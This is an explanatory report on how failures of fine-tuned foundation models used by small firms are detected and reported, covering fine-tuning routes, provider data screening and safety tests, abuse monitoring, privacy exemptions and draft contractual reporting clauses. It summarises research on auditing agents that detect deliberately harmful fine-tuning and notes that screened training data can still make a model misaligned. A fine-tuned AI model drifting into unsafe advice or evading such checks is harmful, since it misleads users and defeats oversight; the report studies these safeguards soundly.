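# Who detects failures when small firms fine-tune and redeploy foundation models

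## How small firms adapt foundation models, and what each party can see

A foundation model is an AI model that a company has trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are examples. Few companies can afford to build one, so a business that wants its own model usually fine-tunes somebody else's, which means training it a little further on the business's own examples. The business then offers the fine-tuned model to customers.

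Fine-tuning can damage a model as well as improve it. A chatbot that used to tell people with chest pain to see a doctor may stop doing so after training on a file unrelated to chest pain. Someone then has to notice the change, find the cause and tell a person who can act. The four main candidates are the company that built the original model, through the usage data it collects; the firm that fine-tuned it, under a contract that requires it to report failures; whichever company the law requires to report failures; and outsiders such as users, researchers, journalists and the volunteers who keep public databases of AI failures. How well any of them could do this depends first on what they can see.

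### The parties

The provider is the company that built the original model. The base model is the model a firm starts from, including any safety training it already has. A modifier is a firm that fine-tunes another company's model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the finished system to use. One firm often does both, but a software company may fine-tune a chatbot and sell it to a clinic, which makes the clinic the deployer. A host is a cloud or inference company that runs a model for the firm without having built it. The user types the question and reads the answer. A "small firm" here is a company with no staff dedicated to testing AI models, whatever its turnover.

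In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) describe a longer chain that also includes data suppliers, app stores and model hubs, which are websites where anyone can download a model. They point out that one company can have several roles in the chain, as Google does by providing Gemini and hosting Meta's Llama. They also say that a modifier may know only part of how the base model was developed, and so may unknowingly weaken its safeguards, while the provider cannot foresee every change that thousands of modifiers will make.

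The gap is worse for small firms. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper on British regulation, Brown (2023) warned that small businesses selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every harm that arises. Brown said they need a way to pass a problem back up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix it.

### What fine-tuning does

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the text it produces for a given input. Training adjusts these weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them further using a much smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with the answer the firm wants.

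Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* includes a sample training file for a chatbot that is factual but sarcastic. Each line contains a standing instruction, a question and the desired answer. For example, when asked who wrote *The Odyssey*, the chatbot should reply that it was just some poet named Homer. The training software runs the model on each example, compares the words it predicted with the words in the file, and adjusts the weights to make the file's answer more likely. A job may make several full passes through the file, called epochs. With enough examples, the model becomes sarcastic even about questions that weren't in the file. Fine-tuning is useful because the model applies what it learned beyond the examples, but it can also pick up an unwanted habit from the data and apply it just as widely.

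A firm can fine-tune its first model with little data or time. Microsoft accepts a file with ten examples, suggests starting with 50 good ones and advises hundreds or thousands for a successful result. Training takes minutes to hours, during which the firm can watch two measures on a dashboard, loss and token accuracy. Both measure how closely the model reproduces example answers of the kind the firm supplied, so a model can score well on both even if it has started to give dangerous advice on another subject.

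Changing every weight is expensive, so Microsoft and Google both offer a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model keeps its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Take one matrix, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million weights. Full fine-tuning may alter all of them. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a correction made from two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and 4,096 columns. The tuned model then computes with

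W + BA

in place of W. If r is 16, the firm trains 131,072 numbers for this matrix, less than one per cent of the original. The thin matrices together form an adapter. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lets the customer choose its size, with the advice that a larger adapter can learn harder tasks but needs more data and more time.

Even a small adapter can change a model's behaviour substantially, because it affects every answer the model gives. A firm can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it permanently into W. After merging, only a comparison with the original weights will show what the firm changed.

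### Three routes, and what each party can see

On the first route, the firm fine-tunes the model on the provider's platform. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* divides the work into four parts: build a dataset, upload it, start a training job, and evaluate the result. OpenAI trains the model, checks its safety before allowing deployment, and runs it on OpenAI's servers to answer customers' questions, without giving the firm the weights.

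The other two routes begin with an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. The firm may have a host run the fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists 24 such models, including versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's own Gemma, some with only one billion weights. CoStar, a property-data company, took this route for its site Homes.com. Microsoft says CoStar chose a small model from the French company Mistral because it was cheaper and quicker to deploy than the largest models.

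A firm can also tune and run the model entirely on machines it controls. This can take little hardware, as Google's sample code serves a tuned model from a single graphics card. Combining the cloud with other machines is common enough that Google lets customers train on its cloud, export the tuned model and run it elsewhere.

| Route | Who holds the training data | Whose machines handle the conversations | Who is placed to see the harm |
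|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's platform | Modifier and provider | The provider's; the deployer can keep its own logs | User; deployer, if the user complains; provider, if it shows in the text |
| Open-weight model run by a host | Modifier and host | The host's; the deployer can keep its own logs | User; deployer, if the user complains; host, if it shows in the text |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Modifier | The deployer's | User; deployer, if the user complains |

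The table shows where the data are, but not who reads them. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* says that customers' training data stay inside Amazon's environment. Amazon's machines therefore hold the file, but that statement doesn't establish whether any person or program there examines it. Similarly, OpenAI stores responses from one of its main interfaces for 30 days by default, so they can be inspected later, but this doesn't mean that they will be. Data that reach a provider or host automatically, such as prompts, outputs and warnings from filtering software, are called telemetry.

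Every party sees least in the last column, because most harm happens away from the screen. For example, a patient may take the wrong dose at home. If nobody complains, the most any company has is a transcript that reads like a normal conversation.

Some arrangements don't fit into a single row. Microsoft runs OpenAI's closed models on its own cloud, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* includes Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. In both cases, what the provider learns about the modifier's work depends on what the host passes on.

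### OpenAI's withdrawal in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service, the best-known one run by a model provider. From 7 May, it refused training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on its platform. From 2 July, it also refused jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

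A fine-tuned model works only as long as its base model does. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027. A firm that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the result for about eight days, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI's sales team. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives an earlier shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smallest GPT-4.1 model.

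OpenAI attributed the shutdown to falling demand. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". A firm can now often get the behaviour it wants by writing better instructions, without changing the weights.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Google offers it for its Gemini models, and its current examples use Gemini 3.5 Flash. Amazon offers it for its Nova models. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to let existing customers train GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. For new customers, training was to end when the base models retired in October 2026. Hosts have also added open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support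 for open-weight models* (2026) promises developers better accuracy without deep expertise in machine learning. Amazon also made its fine-tuning interface compatible with OpenAI's, which makes it easier to move software written for OpenAI's service to Amazon's.

The closure matters for detection because it reduces use of the only route on which the provider has both the training file and the conversations. How much it matters depends on where OpenAI's former customers go, and there is little evidence on that.

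Small firms may give up fine-tuning. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems. Voss says a few specialist companies train models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Voss has a commercial interest in the second kind of work, and so does Tessl, which published Sawers's article, but OpenAI's own account of demand supports the same view.

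The evidence for a move to open-weight models comes mostly from large firms. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese models in American business. They found that these models were already widely used and that much of this use was hard to track. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) names the three companies they examined as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, and lists the uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. All three are large companies with ample engineering staff. The committees were also arguing for an American alternative, which gave them reason to stress how far the Chinese models had spread. Nor does using an open-weight model necessarily mean that a firm has fine-tuned it.

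Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer or had paid one. Without a contract, payments or traffic on its own servers, a provider has no routine way to learn who uses its model, let alone how the tuned versions behave. It took a congressional investigation to establish this much about two well-known companies, and nobody is likely to make the same effort for a firm of twelve people. The congressional committees added that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, so even the deployer may not know which base model it is running.

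### How many modifiers there are

Publicly available figures only approximate the number of modifiers, and most are old. Williams and colleagues estimate that there are thousands, including firms that alter a model without retraining it. One indicator they cite is the more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, many of which appear to be altered copies of earlier models. The other is the growth of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. The service permits fine-tuning, but the figure includes customers who never fine-tuned a model.

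OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its platform since the launch in August 2023. That is something like a hundred models per organisation, so counting models greatly overstates the number of firms. Every training run produces a new model, and most are presumably experiments that customers never use.

The most recent figure, and the smallest, comes from Microsoft's product blog. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) through fine-tuned versions of those two models. This covers only two ageing models at one host, but it suggests that far fewer firms have a tuned model in steady use than have tried fine-tuning. No comparable figure exists for open-weight models on private machines, because a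 download leaves no record of what the firm did next. "Thousands of modifiers" is a fair lower bound worldwide, and anything more exact would be a guess.

### The six steps of detection

A hypothetical firm with 12 employees, none of whom tests AI models for a living, runs a patient-advice service. It downloads an open-weight model with eight billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of its own past chats. The tuned model then handles 2,000 conversations a day. The firm can run it on its own machine or through a hosting provider.

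Suppose the base model responded to questions about a missed tablet with advice to check the leaflet or ring a pharmacist. The tuned model sometimes responds with advice to take two the next morning, which is harmless with some medicines and dangerous with others. Six things have to happen before anyone can fix this permanently.

1. The behaviour occurs. It may be rare, or depend on a certain phrasing, in which case a short test before launch can easily miss it.
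2. Someone sees it. The patient does, at once. The firm has a transcript if it keeps logs, but at two minutes per conversation a day's transcripts take about 67 hours to read, which is full-time work for eight of the twelve employees.
3. Someone recognises it as a failure. The patient asked because they did not know the answer, and the reply is fluent and confident. An employee without medical training may pass over it too.
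4. Someone traces it to the fine-tuning. The base model might have had the same fault, or the firm's standing instructions might be to blame. To find out, an engineer has to put the same question to both models under the same instructions, many times over, because the answers vary from one attempt to the next. That requires the exact version of the base model the firm started from.
5. Someone reports it. The engineer may prefer to retrain the model quietly. Telling a host, a provider or a regulator costs time and may cost reputation.
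6. The report reaches someone who can act. The firm can withdraw its own model, but only the provider can correct the base model for later users or warn other modifiers of it. A message to a general support address may never get to the people who could do either.

Each step depends on the one before, so the chance that a failure is reported falls with each step. If the behaviour has occurred and each of the other five steps succeeds four times in five, the whole chain succeeds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The four-in-five rate is hypothetical, like the firm, but the calculation shows how a failure can go unreported even when nobody in the chain was especially careless.

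If an employee spots the bad advice and the firm switches the model off, the danger to this firm's patients ends at step three, even if the chain goes no further. But if the chain stops there, nobody outside the firm learns that fine-tuning this base model on ordinary chat logs can have such an effect, and another firm may find out the same way. Contractual reporting, a duty under a contract, licence or terms of service to tell another company about failures, is one attempt to pass that knowledge on.

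A detected failure may be an incident, a hazard or a safety regression. If a patient takes the double dose and falls ill, the event is an incident, because the AI system's behaviour has led to harm. If the patient doubts the advice and rings the pharmacist instead, it is a hazard, an event that could have led to harm. The transcript may be identical in both cases, so only someone who knows what the patient did afterwards can tell them apart. A safety regression is a loss of safe behaviour relative to the base model. An engineer can find one by testing the fine-tuned model against the base model before any patient uses the service.

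## The case for detection by the model provider, through usage data

The company that built the base model is usually best equipped to run that comparison. It employs people whose job is to test models. The patient-advice firm would need most of its staff to read a day's transcripts, but a provider can screen them with classifiers, programs that estimate whether a text belongs to a category such as violence or self-harm.

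A provider also serves many customers at once. Suppose a firm's tuned model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. At 2,000 conversations a day, that happens about once every five days, and anyone at the firm who noticed a case would probably take it for a fluke. Now suppose 500 firms have tuned the same base model on similar data, with the same traffic and the same result. The provider would then handle about 100 such conversations a day. If it spotted the pattern, it could look for the cause in the base model or the training method, correct it, and warn all 500 firms, which no single firm could do alone.

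According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. This argument is weaker for accidental failures, which may not resemble one another as an attacker's requests do. For example, 500 models tuned differently from the same base model may make unrelated errors about medicines, loans and boiler repairs.

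Providers can check at four points: the training file, the finished model, the live conversations, and the conversations that software has flagged.

### Screening the training file

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the screening of customers' fine-tuning data for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training starts, software checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories and is not charged. Customers cannot change the severity thresholds. Microsoft stores no copy of the training data for this check.

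OpenAI also rejects some training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer quotes a rejection message saying that the file contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies, or that it attempts to create outputs that do. The message doesn't identify the examples or the policy. The customer reports that OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing in the data, even at a very strict setting, and that the same file had been used to train GPT-3.5 without trouble. One customer's account doesn't establish that the file was clean, but a firm with no testing staff would struggle to act on such a message either way.

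OpenAI keeps uploaded training files until the customer deletes them. This applies even to customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI leaves their prompts and responses out of its monitoring logs, because the arrangement does not cover the fine-tuning service.

Screening of this kind can catch a file full of threats or abuse. It may miss a wrong dose in the patient-advice firm's old chats about tablets and appointments, because a wrong dose is not violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) also found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

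### The test before deployment

Testing the finished model avoids part of this problem, because it measures how the model behaves after training. Microsoft's software holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and checks for the same four types of harm. If harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy the model. The customer again learns which categories failed and pays nothing for the training run.

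OpenAI tests for 13 categories, which cover hate, threats, sexual content, violence, self-harm, help with illicit acts, propaganda, sensitive personal data and "advice". Each has its own pass threshold, and a model that fails too many examples in any one category can't be deployed. OpenAI tells the customer which categories fell short, so that the firm can adjust its data and retrain. It defines the "advice" category as advice that violates its policies, so this test might not protect the patient with the missed tablet, because advice can comply with every policy and still be wrong. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations to check that the model suits their purpose.

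Both companies describe a test against a fixed limit, which can miss a safety regression. Suppose the limit in some category is five harmful answers in a hundred test questions, and the base model gives one in two hundred. A tuned model that gives four in a hundred would pass, and the firm would learn only that it had passed, even though it gives harmful answers eight times as often as the base model.

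Microsoft's service logs only the final verdict on each model, "deployable" or "not deployable". This protects the customer's privacy, but Microsoft doesn't have the scores it would need to notice if hundreds of models from one base had all become slightly worse.

The tests also malfunction at times. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model failed after retraining with the same settings on a dataset that had previously passed. The reply was that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. In 2026, in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a different customer described jobs that finished training but whose safety test stopped with an internal error on all three attempts. The customer could not tell whether the model was usable. The thread also refers to a similar fault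 in February that had affected several users with harmless data. These isolated complaints don't show how often the test malfunctions, but they do show that a customer may be unable to distinguish a bad model from a faulty test.

### An auditor that can question both models

A provider could do much more with the data and models it holds. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data, the tuned model and the base model, and asked it to score the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, could read the data, put the same questions to both models and compare the answers. It could also test the tuned model on a standard set of 330 harmful requests and count how many it fulfilled.

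The study covered 13 fine-tuned models, eight deliberately harmful and five benign. All eight harmful datasets were of a kind that ordinary content moderation does not catch. With all its tools and a 1% false-alarm rate on benign models, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs. With only the standard set of harmful requests, the setting closest to the tests that Microsoft and OpenAI describe, it detected 19.4%.

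The agent audited each model 20 times, so the main result is 90 alarms in 160 audits of harmful models and one in 100 audits of benign models. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and when Egler and colleagues allowed none, detection with the full set of tools fell to 6.2%. But ten separate audits, followed by a final agent that reviewed their findings, detected 49.4% with no false alarms, using only the training data and questions to the two models.

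Even a 1% false-alarm rate would create work. If a provider handled 10,000 jobs and 100 of them were harmful, the agent would catch about 56, miss 44 and raise 99 false alarms, so almost two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A large provider could afford to have people review 155 cases, and could probably afford the audits too, although Egler and colleagues list cost among the things that need to improve before the method is used in production.

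The definition of a false alarm matters more for small firms. One of the benign models, trained on text in Kashmiri, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Egler and colleagues classed it as benign because nobody had set out to make it harmful, so a high risk score for it counted as a false alarm. But a small firm needs to know when its model has lost safety by accident. The headline figure measures how well the agent finds sabotage and doesn't show what share of accidents it would find. Egler and colleagues say that subtle, unintended damage from benign fine-tuning remains a challenge for their method.

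### Live conversations

Once customers are using the model, the provider or host can run classifiers on their prompts and the model's answers. Microsoft does this in real time for both base and fine-tuned models, and filters content that exceeds the configured thresholds. This monitoring is the provider's best chance of catching an accidental failure that earlier checks missed. If fine-tuning on harmless data made a model prone to producing graphic violence or encouraging self-harm, the classifiers would have a good chance of flagging it on the first day.

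Microsoft follows up on flags through a separate process it calls abuse monitoring. Software scores each customer's pattern of use. The score rises with the amount and severity of harmful content, and with signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to get around the model's safety rules. A language model may then review a sample of the flagged text. If the result is too uncertain, an authorised employee may read the text. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse. Except in severe or recurring cases, it usually gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem. A customer that fails to do so may lose access.

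Other companies' arrangements are broadly similar but differ in what they keep. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that Amazon's arrangements depend on the model. For versions of Amazon's Nova models that customers build through a service called Nova Forge, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes monitoring by software alone. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out Google's ordinary rules for its own models.

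| Company | What it stores for monitoring, and for how long | Who is exempt | What the customer hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Prompts, responses and classifier results, normally up to 30 days | Customers with OpenAI's approval | For GPT-5, an error and a warning email, then loss of access |
| Microsoft | Text set aside for human review; no period given | Customers with Microsoft's approval; automated review may continue | An email once Microsoft has confirmed abuse |
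| AWS, OpenAI's closed models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Eligible customers, on request | Possibly an email asking about their use |
| AWS, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Eligible customers, until 31 December 2026 | The same |
| AWS, Nova Forge models | No prompts or answers | Not applicable | Possibly a request for information |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement | Possibly a request for clarification |

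AWS sends warnings to the email address on the account, which in a twelve-person firm may belong to whoever signed up years ago, so a warning may go unread. AWS may suspend a customer that doesn't respond.

OpenAI gives the most detail about warnings, but for models that small firms are not fine-tuning, since its supervised fine-tuning covers only the older GPT-4.1 family. If an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends an email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access. A firm can attach an anonymous identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole firm, but this blocking currently applies to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

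All these systems check mainly for customers or users who break the rules. After a bad fine-tune, the firm and the patient are both honest, and the fault is in the model's answer. The patient-advice firm's traffic would contain no violent language or attempts to get round the safety rules, so its abuse score would stay close to zero while the model recommended double doses.

The companies also do not describe comparing usage across customers, which is what makes the provider's position so promising. Microsoft scores customers one at a time and keeps their stored text separate. AWS comes closer with Nova Forge, where it says it may compile and share anonymised classifier results. Those results could reveal a general rise in violent content, but not a rise in bad advice about tablets.

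### Text without consequences

A better classifier would still have data only on the conversation, not on what the patient did next. A provider might look for indirect signs, such as a user who comes back an hour later to describe dizziness. But the user may call a doctor instead, and even if they return, the firm may not send the provider anything that links the two conversations.

The provider may also not know the right answer. The safe dose may depend on an earlier message or on a leaflet that the firm has and the provider doesn't. BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, pointed out in comments to the US AI Safety Institute that a developer who serves a model through its own interface may see something of how the model operates without knowing the context of use. If the customer is a software company that resells the model inside its own product, the developer typically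 doesn't know who the final customers are.

This objection has weakened as models have improved. A provider's newest model could catch many dosing errors in a small fine-tuned model's answers, probably more reliably than an employee with no medical training. Microsoft already uses language models as reviewers, but they check for abuse, not accuracy. Even a very good reviewer would lack the firm's private information, such as a clinic's own protocol or the terms of a particular insurance policy.

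Comparing the tuned model with the base model takes less expertise. The provider could give both models a sample of real questions and look for answers where the tuned one no longer recommends a pharmacist. It would only need to notice that a caution had disappeared, without knowing the correct dose. But firms fine-tune in order to change the answers, and a company that trained its chatbot to be brief might have removed the reminder on purpose. The provider could automatically ask the firm whether it intended the change, at little cost, and the firm would at least find out that its model had changed in a way it hadn't tested.

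### Privacy terms

Detection through usage data requires the provider to read conversations, and many businesses pay for assurance that it won't. OpenAI grants two exemptions, Zero Data Retention and Modified Abuse Monitoring, that keep a customer's prompts and responses out of its monitoring logs, except in rare cases involving images and files. In return, the customer is responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. Microsoft has a similar exemption and warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review.

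Small firms are less likely than large ones to have these exemptions. OpenAI directs applicants to its sales team, and Microsoft sets extra eligibility criteria. Google exempts customers with a Master Agreement by default, but not those on its standard online terms, who presumably include most small firms. Privacy terms therefore weaken the case for provider detection less for small firms than for the market as a whole.

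There are two important exceptions. Firms of any size that handle health records or legal files have a strong reason to apply for special retention controls, and bad advice in those fields does serious harm. The other exception is firms that want their data stored outside the United States. OpenAI offers this only to customers approved for those controls, so a small European firm that wants its data kept in Europe may end up with less monitoring without seeking it.

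In 2026 the leading companies began to change this arrangement. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June and removed zero retention for its most capable models. Business customers objected, and the retreat described in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is more limited than the headline suggests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30 days as the default for all six models on its list, including Fable 5.2, added in November. Eligible customers can have zero retention with the Fable models for their own internal applications, but only until Anthropic introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

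OpenAI is trying to monitor usage without keeping customers' text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company was testing "Private Safety Processing" with early customers in August. The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw a customer's exemption from data retention for particular models, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

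These schemes suggest that providers can do some monitoring while keeping customers' data private. In principle, a signal could show that a tuned model's answers had drifted from its base model's without revealing the answers. But the companies designed the schemes to catch attackers using very capable models. Anthropic's list does not include Claude 3 Haiku, the old model that AWS lets customers fine-tune. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is closing, never qualified for zero retention. Providers are developing the strictest monitoring for their newest models, while small firms mostly adapt older or smaller ones.

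### Open weights and the hosts

The provider receives no usage data from an open-weight model that a firm runs on its own machine. This was part of a broader objection BSA made in 2024 to draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which recommended that developers monitor for misuse after release. BSA said monitoring would not always be feasible because developers distribute models in several ways. A developer may see some of the use through its own interface. It sees less when customers use the model through another company's software product, and contracts or technical measures may hide more. It has no information about use once a customer installs the model on the customer's own premises, and with open-weight release it doesn't even know who the users are.

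BSA had an interest in finding the idea impractical, because its members include Microsoft and OpenAI, which would have had to do the monitoring. Its description of the four cases is still hard to dispute, and the last two cover every firm that runs a downloaded model itself.

For some of these cases, the draft said that developers should ask their distribution channels to monitor use and share what they find. For open-weight models on rented servers, that channel is the host. Like a provider, a host could see patterns across customers who tuned the same base model. BSA rejected this too. It said that many software companies let business customers train a model further on the customers' own data, but that the companies' contracts and privacy policies forbid them to look at that data. There may also be several companies between the deployer and the developer, with no direct contact between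 those two. BSA concluded that deployers may be better placed to monitor.

The large cloud hosts have since shown that BSA's objection was too sweeping. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run automated monitoring on models that other companies built, and keep some of the traffic when their terms allow it. But open-weight models get less coverage. Amazon stores flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models but exempts the open-weight ones, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Google logs every prompt and response for a list of powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft has not evaluated the open models that its catalogue takes from Hugging Face or from Fireworks AI, another host, and tells customers to do their own safety evaluations.

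Hosts also share little data with the provider. Microsoft says prompts, answers and training data on its service are not available to OpenAI. AWS does not share the traffic it retains with the companies that built the models. Google and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of Claude Fable 5 on Google's cloud. Google says customers must enable sharing of the data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stay in Google's cloud. Under the Microsoft and AWS terms, a host could discover that a base model tends to lose its caution after fine-tuning on customer chats, but the provider would have no conversations to learn this from.

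The host could still tell the provider about the finding without sharing the conversations. A short notice that several customers' fine-tuned versions had stopped recommending a pharmacist would reveal no patient's words and would give the provider enough information to start testing. If a firm runs the model on its own hardware, no host can send such a notice, and only the firm has logs.

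## The case for detection by the firm itself, with reporting by contract

The case for leaving detection to the firm also applies when its model runs on another company's servers. Even if that company read every transcript, the firm would often understand the transcripts better.

The firm chose the training data. Suppose a patient rings the twelve-person advice service to ask whether she should really take two tablets. An engineer searches the training file for similar wording and finds that a former employee often gave this advice about a vitamin supplement, for which a double dose was harmless. A provider with the same file could find the phrase too, but it wouldn't know which product the patients had been asking about. The firm also knows which changes in the chatbot's answers it intended, and it usually hears complaints first because patients ring the company named on the website. Once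 it understands the problem, it can switch the chatbot off within minutes.

Providers already expect their customers to check for failures. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to judge whether the model's outputs suit their purposes and whether a person should review those outputs first. OpenAI makes business customers solely responsible for checking that outputs are accurate and appropriate.

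A reporting clause is meant to get what the firm finds to others who use the same base model. Before anything goes wrong, both sides agree what the firm will report and to whom. A contract can name the exact model and the address for reports, which a statute written for every industry can't.

### What a reporting clause contains

The trigger defines which events the firm must report. If it covers only injuries, the provider learns nothing from near misses. If it covers every questionable answer, and an anxious employee questions one conversation in a hundred, the advice service would send 20 reports a day. A duty that begins when the firm "becomes aware" of a failure also gives the firm a reason not to look for failures, so the clause needs to either require a minimum amount of checking or cover failures the firm should have noticed.

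The reporting deadline should start when the firm learns of the failure, because tracing the cause can take weeks and other firms may be running models with the same fault in the meantime.

Reports must go to someone who can test the base model. This is harder to arrange when the firm rents its model from a host, because the firm's contract is with the host. Reports may not get past the host unless it has agreed to pass them on.

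The firm must also keep the evidence. To repeat the comparison between the two models, an engineer needs the exact version of the base model, the tuned weights or adapter, the training file, the standing instructions and the conversations in question. A firm that overwrites the faulty model with a corrected one destroys the best evidence of what went wrong.

Audit rights let the provider inspect that evidence or test the tuned model. For a small firm these can be the most expensive part of the clause, especially if the evidence includes patients' conversations. Finally, the clause needs a penalty for failing to report, which might range from a warning to the loss of the licence.

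Lawyers already recommend some of these terms. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, advises providers of general-purpose AI models to demand timely reports of modifications, audit rights, documentation and an indemnity under which the modifier pays the provider's regulatory fines. The advice concerns the provider's paperwork under the EU AI Act, which does not require modifiers to send information back to the provider. (Article 25(4) does require written agreements between the makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers.) The recommended reports describe what the firm changed, so the advice service could send all of them without mentioning the double dose.

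A clause written for the advice service might read:

> 1. The Firm will tell the Provider within 24 hours of learning that its tuned model gave an answer that injured someone, or within three working days if the answer could have injured someone but did not. The Firm need not know the cause.
> 2. The Firm will ask the tuned model 50 test questions about medicines each month and keep the answers.
> 3. The Firm will send reports to the safety contact in Schedule A. The Provider will reply within two working days.
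> 4. For 12 months after a report, the Firm will keep the tuned model, the training file, the standing instructions, a record of the base model's version, and the relevant conversations with patients' names removed.
> 5. After a report, the Provider may test the tuned model once, at its own cost.
> 6. The Provider will not suspend the Firm for a failure the Firm reported on time. If the Firm knowingly hides a failure, the Provider may end this agreement.
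> 7. If the Provider confirms that the fault may affect other users of the base model, it will warn its customers within ten working days, without naming the Firm or any patient.

The second item stops the firm from avoiding the duty by never looking for failures. The last two items give the firm something in return for reporting. The permission in item seven matters because Anthropic, for example, promises to keep customers' prompts and outputs confidential and to share them only with its own staff, agents and advisers. A provider under such terms could investigate a transcript but would need the firm's agreement before showing it to anyone else.

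### What current terms require

No standard terms from the main providers contain a clause like this. Anthropic's date from June 2025 and were still in force in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page that tracks changes to them. A customer must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes someone has compromised its account or is attacking it, and must answer reasonable questions about whether it is following the usage policy. The terms don't require it to report that the model gave a patient dangerous advice. It can volunteer this as feedback, which Anthropic may use without owing the customer anything.

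OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 is similar. The customer must report unauthorised access to its account. OpenAI promises to email the customer if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. A revised agreement took effect in January 2026, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* quotes the same five-day right from it. A model that had become less cautious about medicines would still do everything it did before, so OpenAI probably would not have to email customers about the change.

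OpenAI has a reporting channel for one kind of customised model. Under its *Service terms* (2026), people who use GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT customised by other users, can report policy violations from inside ChatGPT. A patient using the advice service's own website doesn't have this option.

In its 2024 *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which it has since revised, Google made customers responsible for how they used the model's output and did not ask them to report harmful behaviour.

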